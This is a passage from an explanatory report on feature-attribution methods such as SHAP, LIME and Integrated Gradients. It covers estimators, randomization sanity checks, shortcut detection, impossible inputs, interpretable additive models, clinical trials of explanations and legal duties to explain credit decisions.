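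Newer estimators replace the straight-line formula with a more flexible one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) introduces Regression MSR, which trains a tree ensemble to predict the model's output for each coalition, calculates the trees' Shapley values and then corrects for the trees' prediction errors. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees only to find the important interactions in the odd part and then fits those interactions by regression.

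With about 100 coalitions per feature, OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four test problems with 60 or more features, but on none of the four with fewer features. On a health dataset with 79 features, its squared error was less than a tenth of Leverage SHAP's.

Another approach chooses each new coalition based on the results so far. This saves model runs, but deciding what to try next takes time. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cut this extra time by a factor of up to 1,634 compared with an earlier adaptive method. When each evaluation took at least 0.1 seconds and a few thousand evaluations were enough, ShapleyOG was on average more accurate than the best non-adaptive estimators given the same total time. In Patel's experiment, evaluating a coalition took less than 0.002 seconds, so sampling more coalitions would probably have been better.

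Someone with many predictions to explain can also train a second network to produce the attributions directly. FastSHAP does this for features, and *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) extends the idea to training examples. After training, each explanation takes little more than one pass through the second network. This may suit a hospital with 137,778 patients, but for a single refused applicant, training would take far more computation than it saved. Sarpong and Commey also warn, about a similar method for images, that the second network needs checking. One check is to calculate Shapley values for a sample of cases with a slower method and compare them with the network's output.

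## Can an explanation expose a faulty model?

An explanation can sometimes expose a faulty model, but mostly when someone already suspects the fault. A model can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, mention medical models that relied on chest tubes instead of signs of disease. A chest tube is a treatment, so a model that detects one mainly finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Attributions seem able to reveal the problem, since a developer who saw the tube highlighted on a map would know that something was wrong.

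### Randomization checks

An explanation can't expose a fault in a model unless it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers meet this condition. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either in one layer or in progressively more layers starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Both changes destroy what the network had learned about how images relate to labels, so maps that depend on the model should change a great deal.

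Plain gradients and GradCAM both passed the test. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back to the input, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. With signs included, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once.

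In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients against an earlier paper by the same group. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, and a black baseline gives all of them an attribution of zero. Two maps that share so many zeros correlate almost perfectly when signs are ignored. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as for two maps made by multiplying one image by different sets of random numbers. They accepted that a careless display could still mislead, because people look at the pictures and not the numbers.

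In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed failed sanity checks to the tasks used. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may produce a map that highlights it. They built images from two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop then highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed the check.

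Passing the check doesn't prove much either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. An explanation that repeated the refused applicant's own values, (1, 1), would fail the check, while two random numbers would pass. Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the upper layers become random, because the lower layers still filter out the same parts of the image. In their tests, which hid parts of each image, Guided Backprop was more faithful than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

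Researchers still use the randomization check, but the result can depend on how they measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, yet their top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would produce. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as one diagnostic among several, which seems right. A failure is a reason to look more closely at both the method and the task.

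### Faults that nobody suspects

An explanation method can depend on the model and still not help anyone find a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults to see whether explanations would reveal them. They added a spurious signal, a clue with no real connection to the task, to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and the signal was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

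They called a model faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class with the signal. A normal model had to switch less than 10%. They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. These are the scores for images with a tag, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
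|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. On the dog photographs, the difference between the two cases is so small that a developer can learn almost nothing from a bright tag.

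A developer who has never thought about tags may look only at images without one. On those images, the maps from faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods in the table. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the fault, but this similarity is fairly weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. Still, developers rarely have a normal model to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

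Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points to every application from one branch, using a feature that is 1 for that branch and 0 for all others. With a baseline of 0, applicants from the other branches get an attribution of exactly 0 for this feature, so an auditor could read a thousand of their explanations without finding the fault. To find it, the auditor has to pick an applicant from that branch, which people usually do because they already suspect a problem.

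The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. A map can show that the background mattered but not whether the reason was the blur, the colour or the grass. Influence functions had the same limitation with tags as the maps did. They ranked more of the tagged training images highly only when the test image also had a tag. In a trial with 200 people, no method led participants who hadn't been warned about the signal to reject the faulty model conclusively.

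*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown signals after all. Later work has mostly made the problem look harder.

### The watermark test

Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures had the watermark. The third had no watermarks.

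The networks that could use the watermark as a clue did so. They scored a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on images like their training data, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average area, regardless of how the network was trained. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance. The network's training, in which the watermark was either a useful clue or equally common on cats and dogs, explained only 2% to 3%.

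Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to what stands out in an image. They then reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures were the same, but GradientSHAP now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it. GradientSHAP multiplies slopes by the distance from a baseline. A baseline of zero would explain the result, because the bright pixels would then be close to it.

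The test is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, though. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs of the attributions, which was one of Sundararajan and Taly's complaints about the earlier checks. Signs might have shown which networks took the watermark as evidence for "dog". The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on a test set where half the images had one, so the watermark affected their output and probably deserved some of the importance the maps gave it. All the networks were also of one standard type. Still, a developer who used these maps with default settings would have seen a bright watermark every time and could have concluded that a sound model was faulty.

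Even a faithful attribution can make a useful feature look like a shortcut. Suppose a lender's records overstate some applicants' debts by an amount x3, and the model scores people by x1 − x3, their recorded debt minus the error. The error alone doesn't help predict who will repay, but subtracting it corrects the recorded debt. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, and deleting it would make the predictions worse. Checking whether the feature alone is associated with the outcome helps distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut.

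Some methods look for unsuspected faults more directly. SpRAy, described in the *Reproducibility study*, groups the attribution maps of many images. An odd cluster can reveal a shortcut that nobody had guessed, provided the maps are informative. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this reveals shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attributions miss.

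### Inputs that never occur

KernelSHAP and LIME also query the model about combinations of feature values that never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that shuffling values between people can produce retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

In the earlier population, each borrower has either both debts and missed payments or neither. A rival lender's model adds 100(x1 − x2) to the first lender's score. The extra term is zero for every real borrower, so the two lenders make identical decisions, and past loans could not be used to tell which formula is better.

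| | First lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|
| Score at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Score at (1, 0), never occurs | 3 | 103 |
| Score at (0, 1), never occurs | 2 | −98 |
| Score at (1, 1) | 9 | 9 |
| SHAP value for debts | 5 | 105 |
| SHAP value for missed payments | 4 | −96 |

The arithmetic in the rival's explanation is correct, since 105 − 96 = 9. But the applicant would conclude from it that missed payments lowered the score by 96 points, which is true only of imaginary borrowers.

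LIME with equal weights also gives 105 and −96, and so does Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which runs through points such as (½, ½), where there are no borrowers. The slopes along this line measure how the model's output changes when debt changes while missed payments stay fixed. The same problem arises when the path fades a photograph in from black, because the network was probably never trained on half-faded photographs.

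Borgonovo and colleagues found an example in a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. Their model, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, explained about 92% of the variation in the test prices, so it was not obviously bad. For one house, it predicted a price of 6.0, compared with an average of 22.5, but the SHAP value for the house's property tax was 448. SHAP had calculated this value using the model's predictions for made-up versions of the house, including a predicted price of about −1,000.

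The effect was small for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. That makes sense for the forest, because it averages past prices and so can't predict outside their range. The harm from impossible inputs therefore depends a lot on the model.

### Realistic samples and error bars

One remedy is to use conditional Shapley values, although they can credit a feature that the model never uses. The two lenders would then get identical explanations, because the values would depend only on predictions for real borrowers. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) estimates these values either by training a generative model to fill in the absent features realistically or by training a model to estimate the value function directly.

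The results also depend on how well the sampling works. Borgonovo and colleagues measured how much the regression relied on each housing feature by shuffling that feature's values. One feature's importance was about 220 with free shuffling, 54 with one restricted method and 0.72 with another. For Integrated Gradients, Sarpong and Commey list alternatives to the straight-line path, such as a path through blurred copies of the image or a path defined by a generative model.

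Realistic inputs don't necessarily make an explanation easier to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one version of SHAP the clearest, although it draws every absent feature separately and so creates even more impossible combinations of values.

Another remedy is to report how uncertain an attribution is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned LIME and KernelSHAP into Bayesian regressions, which give each feature a range of likely values instead of a single number. They also derived a formula for how many altered copies a user needs. For equally weighted LIME and the first lender's function, where the linear fit is off by 1 point at every corner, it gives about

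4 × 1 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,540 copies

to estimate each slope to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. On average, these explanations were 53% more stable than those from ordinary LIME and SHAP.

More copies shrink the range but not the error of the linear fit, so Slack and colleagues report that error separately. The rival lender's applicant could not tell from either number that 105 and −96 depend on imaginary people. Error bars help in deciding whether debt really outranks missed payments, but they are much less useful for finding a fault.

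### Testing a suspicion

Explanations are safest when treated as hypotheses to test. Adebayo and colleagues determined which models were faulty by adding the tag to images and counting how many predictions changed. This tests a known suspicion better than any map does, and it takes only a few lines of code. Developers need explanations to point to faults they don't already suspect, but the methods did worst at this.

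*UNMASK* (2026) builds testing into the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Suppose a model may be treating the word "Oscar" as a sign of a good film review. The first test compares negative reviews with and without the word. If the model classifies 20% of those with the word as positive, but only 5% of those without it, the shortcut remains a possible explanation. But negative reviews that mention an Oscar may also be milder, so the next step is to change the text and see whether the prediction changes.

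A harmless-looking explanation doesn't show that a model is fair either. Patel notes that researchers have built biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. An auditor worried about discrimination should examine the decisions themselves, for example by comparing refusal rates and errors for similar applicants from different groups.

### Attribution and causation

Attributions describe the model and not the world, and the two can even point in opposite directions.

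Suppose a hospital gives oxygen to all its severely ill patients and to nobody else. The severely ill have a 30% risk of death, which would be 50% without oxygen, and the other patients have a 5% risk. A model whose only input is whether a patient is on oxygen will correctly predict a risk of 30% for those who are and 5% for those who aren't. With a patient not on oxygen as the baseline, every method in this report would attribute +25 percentage points to the treatment. Yet taking the oxygen away would raise a severely ill patient's risk by 20 points.

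The attribution is faithful and the model has no bug. The oxygen is a sign of severe illness, and a model can predict from a sign as easily as from a cause. Clark and colleagues point out that a feature may cause the outcome, result from it or share a common cause with it, and that the model and the attribution can't be used to determine which. Doctors need a trial to find out, or at least data on how ill the patients were and on some who were equally ill but didn't get oxygen.

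A model can also rely on a feature that doesn't cause the outcome without being faulty. The hospital could use this model to decide which patients to watch most closely, as long as its doctors keep giving oxygen to the same kinds of patients. If they started giving oxygen to everyone as a precaution, the model would predict a 30% risk even for people with a sprained ankle.

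## Are these explanations good enough for decisions about people?

Post-hoc explanations can help experts check a model, but on their own they are a weak basis for decisions about people. Some critics want models simple enough to understand, while others want better evidence that a model works, whether or not anyone can understand it.

### Should the model be its own explanation?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using models that people can understand directly. If an explanation matched a complex model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

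This argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the model, such as LIME's linear fit, which gives the refused applicant a score of 8 instead of 9. SHAP's values of 5 and 4 correctly summarise four of the model's scores, much as an average summarises a list of numbers, and aren't meant to reproduce the model. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because the word "explanation" can lead people to conclude too much.

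Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have used race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS didn't use it. The linear model was therefore poor evidence of how COMPAS works, though this doesn't show that COMPAS treats groups fairly.

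Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges must take it into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does. Rudin thinks such models are rare partly because companies can't make much money from a rule that anyone can copy.

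### Explaining a single patient

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) accepts that explanations can help describe a medical model's general behaviour, but not that they can justify a decision about one patient. A doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and has to rely on intuition. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) also argues that trust should come from validating a model and studying its effect on medical decisions.

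Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mostly to images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But if an explanation of a prediction based on a patient's records highlights body mass index and glucose, the doctor knows what these are and can compare them with other test results.

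Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace clinical trials. They suggest using them to discard medically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing why they work, and think X-ray machines are a better one. Only specialists may operate those machines, because the operator has to understand how they can fail.

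Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a well-known case in which a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. Their risk was lower because hospitals treated them more aggressively. An explanation that listed asthma as protective would make most doctors stop and investigate. However, *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) warns that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model is plausible, because they describe associations, not causes. The asthma association, like the link between oxygen and the risk of death, may still predict well. An implausible explanation is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model's predictions are wrong.

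### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

According to Rudin, choosing an interpretable model over a complex one often loses very little accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and correcting the data improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images.

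Additive models offer a way to test this claim, because they can become more complex one step at a time. A first-order additive model adds up one curve per feature:

F(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ...

A second-order model also has terms for pairs of inputs, such as f12(x1, x2). The lender's function is second-order because it has a joint term, which no first-order model can represent.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, trained neural additive models, in which a small neural network learns each term. They compared first-order models with models that included every pair of features and with sparse models, which allow interactions only within small, separate groups of features. These are their accuracies on three datasets:

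| Dataset | Test cases | First-order | All pairs | Sparse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 4,128 | 86.2% | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| COMPAS | 1,056 | 66.5% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| Heart disease | 61 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

Interactions clearly helped on the housing data, where they corrected about 110 predictions. On the COMPAS data, the larger gain was only 16 more defendants predicted correctly, which could be chance. On a fourth dataset, about bicycle hire, a sparse model's accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs of features to about 93% with groups of up to four.

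Testing Rudin's claim also requires a comparison with unrestricted models, and there is little evidence of this kind. In tests by Refaeli and colleagues, an ordinary neural network classified 116 of 154 diabetes cases and 53 of 61 heart cases correctly. Additive models built from the interactions found in such networks got 112 and 51 right. These differences are consistent with a small loss of accuracy but are too small to establish one. The tests also left out boosted trees, which are often the strongest competitor on tabular data. A lender who wants to use an opaque model should first train a readable one on the same data and show how much less accurate the readable model is.

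Additive models aren't always easy to read, either. HELOC, the home-loan dataset, has 22 features in this study, so a model with every pair has 22 curves and 231 surfaces. Even a small additive model can be written in more than one way. The lender's function is identical to

−1 + 5x1 + 4x2 + 4(x1 − ½)(x2 − ½)

In this form the debts seem to add 5 points on their own, and in the original form they add 3. So we can't determine how many points the debts "really" contributed just by reading the model. But anyone with the formula can calculate what would happen if the debts changed, which they couldn't do from an attribution alone.

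### The cost of a proof

Refaeli and colleagues also computed sufficient explanations, which come with a guarantee. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values are enough to keep the decision the same, however the other features vary within a stated range. The goal is to find the smallest such set.

For the refused applicant, suppose that each feature can range from 0 to 1. Holding only the debts fixed is not enough, because the score falls to 3 if the missed payments fall to 0. Holding only the missed payments fixed isn't enough either, so the smallest sufficient explanation contains both. But if each feature can change by at most 0.1, the score never falls below 7.74 and the lender always refuses. The smallest sufficient explanation is then the empty set, which is correct but useless to the applicant.

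For a first-order model, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient set of features grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Refaeli and colleagues prove that even limited interactions can make the search as hard as for a general neural network, where the number of checks can grow exponentially. Sparse models avoid this because each small group of features can be checked separately. For models that include every pair of features, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test that is easier to compute and lets the same feature take different values in different terms. Any set that passes is sufficient, but may be larger than necessary.

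Across the four datasets with a first-order comparison, an explanation took on average 1 to 6 seconds with first-order models, 26 to 131 seconds with all pairs of features, and 40 to 243 seconds with sparse pairs. With groups of four features on the bicycle data, only 32% of explanations were usable within the one-hour limit.

Even minimal explanations can contain more than the four reasons that the CFPB considers useful. On HELOC, the sparse method took about 12 minutes per applicant and returned 21% of the features, or between four and five. A simpler search, which drops one feature at a time, took 50 minutes and returned about 12. For German loan applicants, the sparse method returned about six. The guarantees also cover only small changes, of up to a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features. When Refaeli and colleagues let the features in the heart disease data vary over their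 whole range, the average explanation from the stricter test grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

In experiments with clinicians, explanations have usually added little to the prediction itself. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants, from 13 American states, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each was randomly assigned to see predictions with or without image-based explanations, and half of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

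| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment found no clear protection but doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Clinicians didn't reliably benefit even though the explanations showed them that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

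Explanations can also affect people differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the ages of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's predictions and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations that compared parts of each image with training images. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some participants did worse with explanations. Participants also became slightly more confident. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so they would have done better on average by accepting its answer.

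*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

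Greater trust in a model is a benefit only if the model is reliable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust but could do so even when the advice was wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic conditions from faces found the AI support most useful when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their accuracy. If people value an explanation mainly because it matches what they already think, it won't correct many of their mistakes.

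Explanations do help in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. In one, all three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive text. In the other, where people judged the sentiment of a text, the explanations hardly helped because they contained little that people couldn't already work out. This suggests checking, before using an explanation, what the decision-makers don't know and whether the explanation supplies it.

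*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people received AI advice with explanations. Combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than giving people this advice in 11 of the 16. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, but combining independent judgements raised it by 3 percentage points. A hospital may therefore gain more by asking the doctor to decide before seeing the model's answer than by adding a heatmap to that answer.

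### What the law requires

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, but not a full account of the model. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB has withdrawn its 2022 circular, which gave guidance about complex algorithms, but the duty to give reasons remains.

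A SHAP ranking could meet the duty if the lender uses an accepted comparison group, such as applicants who scored just above the pass mark, and checks that the reasons are accurate. A gradient ranking fits the duty less well because it measures how sensitive the score is to small changes, not how the applicant compares with anyone else. It can also leave out a saturated feature.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result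 might be enough, but a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must disclose it to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A SHAP ranking alone would probably fall short of this standard, because it doesn't show what would have changed the result. A gradient comes closer for small changes, but a list of features ranked by slope doesn't show whether any realistic change would have led to approval.

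Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A ranking of features may help explain the main elements but not the system's role, since it doesn't show whether an employee reviewed the score or could overrule it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the amended timetable.

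Under all these duties, the lender produces the explanation and has an interest in making it look harmless. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that providers can manipulate explanations, that outsiders struggle to audit them afterwards, and that the explanations are not enough to contest a decision. A regulator who can query the model is much better placed to check the explanation than an applicant who has only a letter.

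### From a ranking to a reason someone can act on

Suppose the refused applicant receives a letter that lists two reasons, debt first and missed payments second. The ranking is correct, but the applicant doesn't know how much debt to pay off. The score has to fall by 3 points, from 9 to the cut-off of 6. SHAP attributes 5 points to debt, so the applicant might reason that paying off three fifths of the debt would be enough.

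| Change needed for approval | First lender: 3x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2 | Additive lender: 5x1 + 4x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce debts only | 43% | 60% |
| Reduce missed payments only | 50% | 75% |
| Reduce both by the same share | 25% | 33% |

The SHAP values are the same for both lenders, so the applicant can't tell which column applies. The applicant's guess is right for the additive lender but far too high for the first lender, where reducing the debts also weakens the interaction. Someone applying to the first lender who can't pay off 60% of their debts might give up, although paying off 43% would have been enough.

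A counterfactual explanation answers this question directly. In its strict form, it is the closest input that would get the opposite decision. For the first lender, that means about 27% less debt and 22% fewer missed payments. But the applicant can't undo missed payments, so the lender should search only among changes a person can make, which leaves the 43% reduction in debt.

Even then, the applicant needs some assurance about what happens near the suggested point. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its steepness is limited. If the score can't change abruptly and the suggested point is safely below the cut-off, someone who ends up close to that point will also be approved. The lender could also retrain the model while the applicant is paying off the debt, so to make the reason dependable,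 the lender would have to promise to honour the stated target for a fixed period.

This kind of advice suits loans better than medicine. The lender's model determines whether the applicant gets the loan, so lowering the risk score solves the applicant's problem. Lowering a patient's risk score doesn't necessarily improve their health. For the model that predicts higher risk for patients on oxygen, the counterfactual for a severely ill patient would be to stop the oxygen, which would lower the predicted risk but raise the real one.
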